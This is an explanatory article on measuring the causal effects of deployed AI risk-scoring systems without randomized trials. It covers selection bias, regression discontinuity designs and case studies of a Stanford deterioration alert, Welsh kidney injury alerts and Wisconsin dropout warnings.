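# Measuring the causal effects of deployed AI decision systems without randomized trials

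## What an auditor wants to measure, and why simple comparisons mislead

Hospitals, courts, lenders, schools and welfare offices use AI and statistical tools to score people, and staff or software then act on the scores. The causal effect of such a tool is the difference between what happened to the people it scored and what would have happened to the same people under a stated alternative, usually the previous practice. An auditor studies the deployed system, meaning the tool in use together with the people and procedures that act on its output. A sepsis alarm on a ward where a dedicated team answers every alert is therefore a different system from the same alarm on a ward where nurses have learned to mute it.

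Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organization, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Auditors' methods come mostly from economics, epidemiology and statistics. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, acknowledges that evaluators have carried out few impact evaluations of AI so far.

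### From recorded data to an outcome

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from a prediction to an outcome. A model takes recorded facts about a person, X (a patient's chart, a defendant's record, a student's grades), and computes a risk score, R. A rule then sorts scores into categories, most often by labeling anyone whose score exceeds a threshold, t, as high risk. The category informs a decision, D. For example, a nurse gets a page and looks at the patient, or a judge reads a recommendation before ruling on release. If no human is involved, software makes the decision directly from the category. The last step is the outcome, Y, such as sepsis or a missed court date. The paper also includes a variable, Z, for the policy change that introduced the tool, which covers who sees the score and for which cases, what actions they may take,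 and what they must do if they disagree.

On this account, a score changes outcomes only by changing decisions. Telling a doctor that a patient's risk is 80% doesn't affect the patient's health unless someone acts on it. That seems right if "decisions" include those made by the people being scored (a student who learns of an at-risk label might drop a hard course with no advisor involved). An auditor can therefore look separately for the score's effect on decisions and the decisions' effect on outcomes.

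### Four different effects

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. It specifies whose outcome is measured, under which change, and compared with what. Four estimands are common in this field, and an accurate estimate of one can be a poor answer to a question about another.

An auditor may first want to measure how showing a score affects decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which the treatment is whether the judge sees the score in a given case and the outcome is the ruling. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, uses a narrower definition: the effect of presenting a more favorable prediction rather than a less favorable one for the same applicant. The two effects can differ, because reviewers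 might slow down and decide differently when they see any score, yet ignore whether it is high or low. Neither definition requires knowing which decision was right.

The effect of the decision on outcomes is a separate question. Economists have measured how pretrial detention affects defendants, but as Raji and colleagues point out, these studies contain no information about risk tools. They therefore don't show whether an algorithm caused any of the detentions.

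Legislators and hospital boards mostly want to know the effect of deploying the whole system compared with earlier practice. That comparison helps them decide whether to keep or drop the system, but not much else. If the effect is zero, staff may have ignored the scores, or they may have followed them but the intervention was useless, and these two problems need entirely different fixes. The comparison also requires a description of earlier practice, which usually included some way of making the decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an office would do without a model, such as applying manual priority categories or leaving the matter to a judge's discretion.

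Multiplying a system's effect on treatment by the average effect of treatment on outcomes can give the wrong estimate of the system's effect on outcomes. Suppose showing the score raises the share of patients who get early treatment by 10 percentage points, and early treatment cuts the event rate by 5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives half an event prevented per hundred patients. This is right only if treatment helps the patients whose care the score changed as much as it helps patients on average, and they may be the borderline patients it helps least. The calculation also assumes that people respond to a score the same way however often they see it. Raji and Liu model three reasons they might not: a judge who sees scores in only some cases may disregard them for the sake of consistency, one who sees too many high-risk flags may run out of capacity to respond, and one who sees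 the tool's mistakes may stop trusting it.

The last estimand is the difference in any of these effects between groups. An average effect near zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. Using data from Cook County, Illinois, Liu and colleagues estimate that supervised release before trial reduced missed court dates more, on average, among white non-Hispanic defendants than among the other groups they examined. A tool that assigns supervision by risk alone does not account for that difference.

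### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Statisticians define these effects using potential outcomes. Let T be the treatment under study, which can be any link in the chain, such as an alert, a detention, or the introduction of the system. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the treatment happens and Y(0) if it does not, and the effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). At most one of the two can be observed, so every causal estimate has to fill in what is missing. Sometimes neither is observed, as when a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. The notation also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else is treated, which is doubtful on a ward where three nurses have to handle forty alerts.

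Averages are more tractable than individuals. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)] over everyone, where E stands for the mean. The effect on the treated is the same mean taken only over people with T = 1. Now take the raw comparison an auditor can compute from records, the mean outcome of treated people minus the mean outcome of untreated people. Add and subtract one unobserved quantity, the mean outcome that the treated would have had without treatment, and the raw difference splits in two:

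$$E[Y\mid T=1]-E[Y\mid T=0]=\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1]}_{\text{effect on the treated}}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid T=1]-E[Y(0)\mid T=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

Selection bias is the gap that would have existed between the groups if nobody had received the treatment. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that without randomization this bias can be arbitrarily large when outcomes have no upper or lower limit. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), also a textbook, describes it as the difference between a predictive effect and a causal one. In its hypothetical example, smoking marijuana has no effect on how long people live, but smokers could still die younger because people who choose to smoke differ in other ways that affect health.

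Suppose a hospital uses a model to alert nurses to patients who may deteriorate, and it flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 30% of those 200 would have had a serious event, but nurses respond and the rate drops to 25%. Among the 800 patients who weren't flagged, 5% have an event.

The alert lowered alerted patients' event rate by 5 points and prevented events in 10 people. But an auditor who compares the groups finds an event rate of 25% among alerted patients and 5% among the others. Reading that 20-point difference as the alert's effect would make the alert look very harmful. The difference is the sum of the effect on the treated, 25 − 30 = −5 points, and the selection bias, 30 − 5 = +25 points.

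The bias arises because the model flags patients who are already at higher risk. If the hospital had flagged 200 patients by lottery instead, both groups would have had the same underlying rate of 10% (100 expected events among 1,000 patients), and the raw comparison would have been fair. Comparing flagged with unflagged people becomes a worse measure of the flag's effect as the model gets better at separating high-risk from low-risk people.

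Some questions can't be answered even when the averages are known. An auditor concerned with fairness might ask whether, among people whom an intervention would have helped, one group was less likely to get it. Answering that requires identifying the people for whom Y(1) is better than Y(0), but no record contains both outcomes. Liu and colleagues note that an auditor can recover the answer by assuming that the intervention never harms anyone, but this is a strong assumption for interventions such as electronic monitoring.

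### Why adjusting for recorded variables often fails

The usual response is to compare like with like: find alerted and unalerted patients of the same age, with the same diagnosis and the same blood pressure, and average the differences. This recovers the causal effect under two conditions. Among people with identical recorded variables, treatment must be as good as random, a condition called unconfoundedness. And for every combination of those variables there must be some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated:

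$$0<P(T=1\mid X=x)<1$$

That second condition is overlap.

Human reviewers tend to violate unconfoundedness because they act on information that the database does not record. A judge forms an impression of a defendant's demeanor, or a nurse sees that a patient looks gray and confused. If nurses act faster on the patients who look worst, then treated patients are sicker than their charts suggest, and the adjusted comparison still makes the treatment look harmful. A larger dataset does not solve this problem. As Liu and colleagues stress, the observed data cannot be used to determine whether such hidden factors exist, so an auditor has to argue for or against them using knowledge of the workplace or some outside source of variation. An auditor can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result, which is useful but gives a range rather than a definite answer.

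When a system follows a fixed rule, the alerted and unalerted patients don't overlap. If software sends an alert whenever the score exceeds 0.6, and the score is a formula applied to X, then each patient's probability of an alert is either one or zero. An auditor with the formula knows exactly why each alert went out, but has no unalerted patient with a score of 0.8 to compare with the alerted ones. Regression software will still produce an estimate, by extrapolating the pattern among low-risk patients to scores where every patient was alerted. Leaving some of the model's inputs out of the adjustment makes the groups seem to overlap, but it also brings back the confounding. If two patients match on age and diagnosis and only one was alerted, the alerted patient has the bad lab result.

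Many real systems combine the difficulties. A fixed rule generates the alert and a person with private information decides what to do about it.

### Why accuracy does not reveal impact

Developers and vendors mostly report predictive accuracy, often as the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the predicted event above a randomly chosen person who does not. Poor accuracy is a warning sign. The developer of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool, reported an AUC above 0.80, but in an outside validation in 2021, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. But a more accurate tool does not necessarily do more good. Even perfect predictions change nothing if staff ignore them, and Liu and colleagues observe that a weak predictor could in principle help by prompting closer oversight or more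 consistent decisions.

Accuracy also concerns the wrong quantity. A risk model ranks people by how badly they will fare without help, whereas the benefit of helping them depends on Y(1) − Y(0). The two rankings sometimes agree, but a 2003 study discussed by Liu and colleagues found that they did not in a US program that assigned unemployed people to mandatory re-employment services. The model predicted time on unemployment benefits better than earlier models had, but predicted time was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about models that flag people for outreach, finding that the model with the best accuracy score is generally not the one that makes the outreach most effective.

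Watching accuracy after launch can mislead even more. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer center that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone and wants to treat fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth and reserves treatment for patients with a good prognosis, those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation. The patients who lose treatment are the ones it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model's AUC goes up. Had the center previously treated no one, the same rise in AUC would have meant that the model did good. (These results hold in a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike.)

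The hospital example has the opposite problem. Before the alert, 30% of flagged patients had an event, as the model predicted. Afterwards, 25% did. The model now overstates their risk because the alert helped them. If nurses' response to the alert cut the event rate among flagged patients to 5%, it would match the rate among unflagged patients, and the alert would look worthless as a predictor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, a model whose predicted risks match observed rates both before and after it starts guiding treatment has changed no outcomes.

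Inferring impact from accuracy therefore requires a further assumption. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) make the natural assumption that a correct prediction never leaves a person worse off than an incorrect one would have. They acknowledge that this may fail where physicians act against the predictions. Data from an earlier trial of two models can refute the assumption, if patients did better under the model that was wrong about them, but cannot prove it.

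### What a randomized trial would supply

Random assignment removes selection bias. If a coin toss determines who is treated, the treated and untreated groups have the same expected Y(0), so the second term of the decomposition is zero and the raw difference is the effect. In the example, the hospital would deliver the alerts for a random half of the patients the model flags and silence the rest. The expected event rates would be 25% with alerts and 30% without, a benefit of 5 percentage points.

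To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance level, the hospital would need roughly 1,250 flagged patients in each arm. At one flag per five patients, that means about 12,500 admissions. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, count expense among the main obstacles to trials of clinical AI. Ethics is another, because it is hard to defend silencing an alert that staff believe in, or detaining people by lottery. Trial results also go out of date quickly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that running a new trial for every model update is typically infeasible.

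The UK guidance is more optimistic. It argues that evaluators can often randomize access to an AI tool, the date of access, or encouragement to use it, because software controls who can use the tool and when. This is good advice for a department planning its own rollout, but it is much less useful to a regulator or journalist who arrives after every ward or courtroom has the system and has no authority to switch it off anywhere. Such auditors may struggle to get any access to the system, because companies are concerned about trade secrets and privacy. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum be able to submit queries to a model and record its outputs. That would show them what score a given person gets, which is the first link in the chain, but not what anyone does with the score.

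Writing down the trial helps even an auditor who cannot run it. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, recommends specifying the hypothetical trial before working with the data: who is eligible, which strategies it compares, when follow-up starts, what the outcome is, and what action the model's output is supposed to trigger. This rules out many bad comparisons, because no one can say what the control group would have been.

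### Bundled treatments and the available designs

Writing down the trial also means defining the treatment, which is difficult because organizations seldom introduce a tool on its own. A bundled treatment is a set of changes introduced together, whose separate effects a single comparison cannot distinguish. For example, Kentucky's 2011 bail law, as Liu and colleagues describe it, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and asked them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. A comparison of rulings before and after the law measures the combined effect of more attention to the score, a presumption of release, and a duty to explain exceptions.

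Whether this is a defect depends on the question. The package is the right treatment to evaluate for a legislature deciding whether to keep the law, but not for a vendor who credits the algorithm with the results. The hospital has the same problem if it hires two sepsis nurses in the month the alert goes live. Its overall event rate falls from 10% to 9%, or perhaps further, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the nurses.

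Without a randomized trial, auditors look for natural experiments, in which circumstances assigned treatment in a way unrelated to how people would have fared with or without it. Each design below relies on a different source of variation, except the last, which uses none and gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because most of these designs measure an effect for only some of the people a system affects.

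| Design | Variation it uses | Whose effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial (the benchmark) | A lottery over cases, staff or sites | Everyone in the trial |
| Score cutoff (regression discontinuity) | Falling just above or just below a threshold | Cases near the threshold |
| Known assignment rule | Points where the rule, rerun by the auditor, treats nearly identical cases differently | Cases that could have gone either way under the rule |
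| Instrument | An accident, such as an outage that hides scores, that affects outcomes only through treatment | Cases whose treatment the accident changed |
| Assignment to human decision-makers | Strict and lenient reviewers who receive similar cases by rotation | Cases on which the reviewers would disagree |
| Staggered rollout (difference-in-differences) | Different start dates at different sites | Sites that adopted the system, during the period observed |
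| Bounds | None; stated assumptions limit what the missing outcomes could be | The whole chosen population, as a range |

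## Comparing cases just above and below a score cutoff

A fixed alert rule flags every patient with a high score, but it treats nearly identical patients differently on either side of its cutoff. If software sends an alert at any score of 0.60 or more, a patient who scores 0.601 gets one and a patient who scores 0.599 doesn't, though a slightly different pulse reading could have put either patient on the other side. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and below the cutoff and attributes an abrupt change in their outcomes to the treatment that the cutoff triggers.

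Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced the design in 1960 to study merit awards for students whose test scores passed a cutoff. The treatment can be as slight as a printed label. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* takes as its cutoff the level at which a laboratory marks a result as abnormal. Men just above and just below that level have practically the same cancer risk, so a jump in follow-up tests at the cutoff reflects the flag.

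### The effect as a jump

Call the score R, the running variable, and the cutoff c. In a sharp design, every case at or above c gets the treatment and no case below c does. The effect at the cutoff is then the difference between two limits:

$$\tau_{\text{sharp}}=\lim_{r\downarrow c}E[Y\mid R=r]-\lim_{r\uparrow c}E[Y\mid R=r]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid R=c]$$

The first limit is the average outcome as scores approach c from above, where everyone is treated. The second is the average outcome as scores approach c from below, where no one is treated. Their difference equals the causal effect if the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) would each change smoothly with the score as it passes c, an assumption called continuity. Patients with higher scores may still be sicker, because continuity only rules out a jump at c that would have occurred without the treatment. Under this assumption, selection bias shrinks to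 zero as the scores in both groups approach c, even if the database omits much of what makes patients differ.

*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) also describes a stronger assumption, local randomization. Under this assumption, chance alone decides which side of the cutoff a patient falls on within a small window around it. An analyst who accepts this can directly compare average outcomes on the two sides within the window, much as in a trial.

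Under continuity alone, that direct comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose that without alerts the event rate is 20% at a score of 0.60 and rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 of score, and that an alert cuts it by 4 points. If patients are spread evenly, those between 0.55 and 0.60 have an average event rate of 17.5%. Those between 0.60 and 0.65 would have averaged 22.5% without alerts, but average 18.5% with them. Comparing the two averages makes the alert appear to raise the event rate by one point. But a line fitted to the lower group reaches 20% at the cutoff and a line fitted to the upper group reaches 16%, which gives the true effect, a 4-point reduction.

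Local linear regression fits those two lines, using only cases within a distance h of the cutoff, the bandwidth. On each side the analyst chooses the intercept a and slope b that minimize

$$\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{R_i-c}{h}\right)\bigl(Y_i-a-b(R_i-c)\bigr)^2$$

and the estimated effect is the upper intercept minus the lower one. The kernel K sets how much each case counts. Most analysts use a triangular kernel, whose weight falls in a straight line from one at the cutoff to zero at the edge of the window. With a cutoff of 65 and a bandwidth of 7, a patient at 68.5 counts half as much as a patient at 65.

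Choosing the bandwidth h is the hard part, because a narrow window leaves few patients and a noisy estimate, while a wide one fits a straight line to a relationship that may be curved. Standard software picks the bandwidth that minimizes the expected squared error, which combines the noise with the error from curvature. Some of the curvature error remains at that bandwidth, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for it. Robust bias-corrected intervals subtract an estimate of that error and are wider to allow for uncertainty in the estimate.

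### When the cutoff only changes the chance of treatment

Staff often depart from a rule. In a fuzzy design, crossing the cutoff raises the share of cases that get the treatment, but not from zero to one. The analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in treatment:

$$\tau_{\text{fuzzy}}=\frac{\lim_{r\downarrow c}E[Y\mid R=r]-\lim_{r\uparrow c}E[Y\mid R=r]}{\lim_{r\downarrow c}E[T\mid R=r]-\lim_{r\uparrow c}E[T\mid R=r]}$$

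If crossing the cutoff lowers the event rate by 2 points and raises the share treated by 40 points, the ratio is −5 points. This is a local average treatment effect, meaning the average effect among the cases whose treatment the cutoff changed. This interpretation requires that crossing the cutoff affects outcomes only through the treatment, and that it doesn't lead staff to withhold treatment from anyone they would otherwise have treated.

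Cattaneo and Titiunik illustrate the arithmetic with a 2021 study by Goulden and colleagues, which tested whether the contrast dye used in CT scans damages kidneys. The study covered 156,028 emergency patients with suspected blood clots in the lung. Guidance recommended a scan with the dye for patients whose level of D-dimer, a blood marker, was above a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were about ten years older on average than those below it, but the age gap was much smaller near the cutoff. The estimated effect on long-term kidney function was −0.1 units for crossing the cutoff (95% interval −1.2 to 1.1) and −0.4 units for the scan itself (−4.9 to 4.0). The second interval is almost four times as wide, which implies that crossing the cutoff raised the share of patients scanned by only about 25 percentage points.

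For an alert, the choice between the formulas depends on which treatment the auditor is studying. If the software always fires at the cutoff, a sharp design measures the effect of the alert itself. To measure the effect of the bedside review that the alert requests, the auditor needs the fuzzy ratio and must assume that the alert affects patients only through that review. That assumption is hard to believe, since a doctor who sees an alert might order a blood test and skip the review.

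### Checks on the design

No test can prove continuity, but several can expose a failure.

Analysts check for bunching, a jump in the number of cases at the cutoff. A nurse who wants extra help for a patient might retake the blood pressure until the score crosses the line, and patients with persistent nurses would then be overrepresented just above it. The McCrary test estimates the density of scores on each side and tests whether the two estimates differ at the cutoff. Cattaneo and Titiunik treat covariate balance as the main check. The analyst runs the same regression with age or prior illness as the outcome. Since an alert can't change either one, a jump in either at the cutoff means the two groups differ.

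In a placebo test, the analyst looks for an effect where none should exist, either at a score where nothing changes or at the real cutoff in data from before the system went live. The analyst can also repeat the main analysis with other bandwidths, and without the cases closest to the cutoff, where any manipulation would be concentrated.

An auditor also has to ask staff whether anything else changes at the same score. If patients above the cutoff also move to a better-staffed ward, the comparison measures the combined effect of the AI system's decision and the ward change, and every statistical check could still pass.

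### The Stanford deterioration alert

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to an alert at Stanford Hospital. Its data come from 2021 and 2022, so the study is more useful now as a worked example than as evidence about current tools. The alert used the Epic Deterioration Index, a regression model sold by the health-records company Epic Systems, which turns 31 clinical measurements into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. On four general medical units, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who were instructed to hold a structured huddle, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. The main outcome was an escalation in care, defined as a call to the rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to the ward),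 a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiopulmonary arrest.

Of 9,938 patients, about 950 had a highest score within 7 points of the cutoff of 65, about 600 of them below it and 350 above. Restricting the comparison to these patients removed much of the difference between the groups. In the whole cohort, the median age was 66 among patients whose scores stayed below the cutoff and 79 among those whose scores reached it. Among patients within 7 points of the cutoff, the median ages were 75 and 78.

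| Outcome or test | Bandwidth (points) | Estimated jump at 65, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations, main analysis | 7 | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Escalations, bandwidth chosen by software | 6.09 | −11.9 (−22.3 to −1.5) |
| Escalations, curved lines instead of straight | 10.22 | −14.3 (−26.0 to −2.6) |
| Transfers to intensive care | 6.04 | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Rapid response calls or arrests | 8.24 | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
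| Deaths in hospital | 9.72 | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |
| Escalations without a live alert (placebo) | 10.9 | 2.7 (−3.7 to 9.1) |

The main estimate is a large benefit, but its interval is wide, ranging from a reduction of less than one point to a reduction of 20 points. The study detected no change in deaths, but the interval for deaths is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

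Gallo and colleagues set the bandwidth at 7 by hand because an outlying point below the cutoff seemed to distort the automatic choice of 6.09. This made the estimate smaller, so they are unlikely to have chosen the bandwidth to exaggerate the effect. A more serious concern is that the intervals include zero at bandwidths above 9 points. Wider windows contain more patients and normally give narrower intervals, so the estimate must have moved toward zero. The relationship between event rates and the score may be curved, which would make estimates from wide windows misleading. The larger effect found with curved lines fits that explanation. But the larger estimates from narrow windows may also be due to chance, and with 950 patients it is difficult to tell which explanation is right.

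The other checks found no problem. The McCrary test showed no bunching, and the study found no significant jump in age, a comorbidity index or the time from admission to the highest score. These are only three characteristics, though. Hispanic patients made up 17% of the group just below the cutoff and 11% of the group just above, and the study reports no test of whether that difference is a jump or part of a gradual trend. For the placebo, the researchers used patients from before the launch and from units without the alert, whose scores the software had computed but not shown to staff. The estimate for these patients was a rise of 2.7 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it gives no sign that escalations drop at 65 for a reason unrelated to the alert.

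### The problem with using the highest score

A patient in hospital for a few days has hundreds of scores, but the analysis needs one per patient. Gallo and colleagues used the highest, excluding any recorded after an escalation or death. The highest score shows whether a patient ever triggered an alert. But an alert changes care, and care can change later scores, so the highest score, which is the running variable, can be partly a result of the treatment.

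A patient whose score reaches 66 might have reached 75 without an alert. If prompt treatment brings the score down, the patient's maximum score stays at 66, and the analysis counts this very sick patient as a borderline case. This doesn't happen below the cutoff, where no one gets an alert. The group just above the cutoff therefore contains extra high-risk patients, which makes the alert look less helpful than it was.

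Gallo and colleagues anticipated the objection and wrote that, for patients near the cutoff, little or no time passed between the first score of 65 or more and the highest score. They also saw no bunching of scores at 65, which they would have expected if alerts had held scores down. Even if alerts did hold scores down, they argued, this would bias the results toward finding no effect.

The short delays are weak evidence. An alert that works would also produce them, because a patient whose score falls after the alert reaches their maximum score at the first crossing. The placebo test can't detect this effect of alerts on later scores, because silent scores triggered no alerts.

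The arguments about bunching and the direction of bias need some mathematics. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, supplies it for a simplified patient with two scores, taking the Stanford study as motivation without reassessing its result. When alerts can only lower later scores, or can only raise them, the bias is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{f_+-f_-}{f_+}\,(m-\mu_0)$$

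Here f₊ and f₋ are the densities of the highest score just above and just below the cutoff, m is the average untreated outcome among the patients whom feedback adds to or removes from the group just above, and μ₀ is the average untreated outcome among patients just below. If the relative jump in density is 10% and the added patients' risk of an escalation is 30 percentage points higher than that of patients just below, the alert looks 3 points less effective than it is. A smooth density would mean no bias, which supports the reasoning about bunching in this case. But with so few patients near 65, a test could easily miss a 10% jump, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the jump is zero.

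Alerts can also raise later scores. Staff who respond to an alert order more tests and take vital signs more often, and a model that draws on the record may compute a higher score as a result. Hait simulates an alert that truly cuts risk by 4 points:

| How the alert changes the later score | Effect the highest-score analysis converges on (true effect −4.00) |
|---|---|
| No change | −4.00 |
| Lowers it by a quarter of the score's range | −2.00 |
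| Lowers it by half the range | +1.00 |
| Raises it by an eighth of the range | −4.36 |
| Lowers it by half the range for some patients, raises it by half for as many others | +1.00 |

The bias can therefore exaggerate a benefit or make it look like a harm, as well as shrink it toward zero. In the mixed case the density is smooth, so a bunching test would not detect the bias however large the sample. Narrower bandwidths and machine-learning adjustment for patient characteristics do not remove it.

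On balance, the reply is more convincing than some of the evidence offered for it. In Hait's simulations, the large distortions all hide a benefit, and the only exaggeration is slight. The simulations are only a rough guide because real patients have hundreds of scores, but feedback seems more likely to have hidden part of a benefit at Stanford than to have produced a false 10-point one. Chance is the bigger concern because the interval around the estimate only just excludes zero.

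Hait recommends reporting a second analysis that uses a score recorded before any alert, such as the first score of the stay, in a fuzzy design. In the simulations, this recovers the true effect, provided that early and late alerts work equally well. On a ward that computes scores every 15 minutes, the estimate would be noisy. Few patients arrive with a score near 65, and many who arrive at 64 will cross the cutoff within hours, so the jump in treatment would be small.

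### What the Stanford estimate covers

The estimate measures the combined effect of the model, alert, huddle and checklist. Gallo and colleagues say they did not measure the effect of the score alone. A huddle triggered by a simpler score, or by a nurse's judgment, might have worked as well, and the same alert without a huddle might have had no effect.

The outcome is also hard to interpret because staff decide whether to call the rapid response team or move a patient to intensive care. Fewer escalations could mean that patients were healthier or that the huddle replaced a call the nurse would otherwise have made. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes 11 New Jersey hospitals where alerts from the same index went directly to the rapid response team. After the rollout, team activations among high-risk patients rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays,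 while deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The study didn't compare patients around a cutoff, and the hospitals also trained staff, so it doesn't isolate the alert's effect on deaths. But Stanford's measure would have counted the additional activations as bad outcomes.

The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near 65. Of the 771 patients in the cohort's baseline table who reached that score, 421 went above 72, outside the window. Multiplying 10.4 percentage points by all 771 would give about 80 prevented escalations, but the design doesn't support that figure. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may be redundant for patients with very high scores, because staff can already see that they are deteriorating.

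### Newer clinical studies and changing models

Few studies of clinical AI have used score cutoffs. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review of nursing-related research, describes evaluations of sepsis monitors, fall-prevention tools and message sorting, but only the Stanford study among them uses a cutoff. Researchers have used cutoffs more often outside medicine, for example to study a school warning system in Wisconsin, content moderation at Facebook and pretrial risk scores in Kentucky.

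The largest recent clinical example tests a simple rule instead of a learned model. In Wales, laboratory systems alert doctors to possible acute kidney injury when creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises by a set amount. Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury on healthcare*, used a fuzzy design and a protocol fixed in advance to study about 860,000 hospital encounters and 350,000 in the community. Among hospital patients whose alert depended on the cutoff, alerts changed mortality by +1.31 percentage points (−3.07 to 4.74) and admissions or readmissions by +0.13 points (−3.82 to 4.21). Alerts had a clearer effect on recorded diagnoses, which rose by 5.88 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that alerts had no effect on survival, but the data don't establish this, because the interval includes a 3-point reduction in deaths,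 which would matter a great deal. A fuzzy design can give imprecise estimates even with national data, because only patients near the cutoff contribute much and dividing by the jump in treatment magnifies the noise.

When a hospital retrains its model on recent patients, whether one patient got treatment can change the scores of later patients, which violates an assumption of the standard design. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose comparing patients on the whole set of scores they would have received under each version of the model and threshold. They have tested the method only in simulations. In one, a clinic adjusted its threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%, and the method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 points (19.3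 to 28.8), against a true effect of 24.7. To use the method in practice, an auditor would need every past version of the model and threshold, and the inputs to rescore each patient.

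## Cutoff studies in schools, courts and content moderation

The Stanford estimate was imprecise partly because only about 950 patients scored near the cutoff. Schools, courts and platforms apply cutoffs to many more people, but only a small share score close to them. Crossing a cutoff may also change the treatment for only some cases, or change several things at once.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

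Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The software estimates the probability that each public school student in grades 5 through 8 will graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student and the school, such as test scores, attendance and family income. School staff can see the score and a label of low, moderate or high risk on a state website. High school counselors mainly use the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommends starting with the high-risk students but doesn't require it, and each school chooses what help to offer.

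*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to graduation. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The system ranks students well, with an AUC of 0.80, but the AUC could have been just as high if no counselor had opened the website.

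To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. The software labels a student high risk if the score plus a margin of error, about 0.03 for nearly every student, is below 0.785. A student with a score of 0.754 is high risk and one with 0.756 is moderate. Among students within 0.01 of the cutoff, getting a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). Getting a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

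An effect of 5 points would be large for a label. Perdomo and colleagues note that it is roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But only 1,888 students fell inside the window, and a study would need almost four times as many to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Widening the window to include more students doesn't solve this problem. The estimate drops to 2.4 points (−2.5 to 7.3) with a window twice as wide, and rises to 5.7 (−4.0 to 15.5) with a window half as wide. The researchers consider these results consistent with one another, and the intervals support that, but the intervals also include effects too small to matter. The usual checks showed no bunching at the cutoff and only small differences between the students on either side.

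Comparing students near the cutoff may also miss a benefit to students with lower scores. A school that starts with the lowest scores reaches the students just under the cutoff last. If forty students are high risk and a counselor has time for thirty, the ten closest to the cutoff get no extra help, and the study would find no effect even if the help worked for the other thirty. The researchers tried to exclude schools that ignored the system by keeping only districts that logged on at least once a year, but the log-in records start in 2018, and these students entered high school between 2014 and 2017.

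### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether Wisconsin needs individual scores at all. Suppose some form of help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. It can do that for anyone whose chance is below 95%, so a targeting system only has to avoid students who are almost certain to graduate and doesn't have to find the ones at greatest risk.

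The researchers trained one model on all the available data on each student and another only on facts about the school and district, then tested both on about 40,000 students. Among the 11% of students ranked least likely to graduate on time, 61% did so under the full model's ranking and 68% under the school-based model's. Both rates are far below 95%. In a grade of about 65,000 students, either list would name about 7,150, and help that raised their on-time graduation rate by 5 percentage points would produce about 360 additional graduates whichever list the state used.

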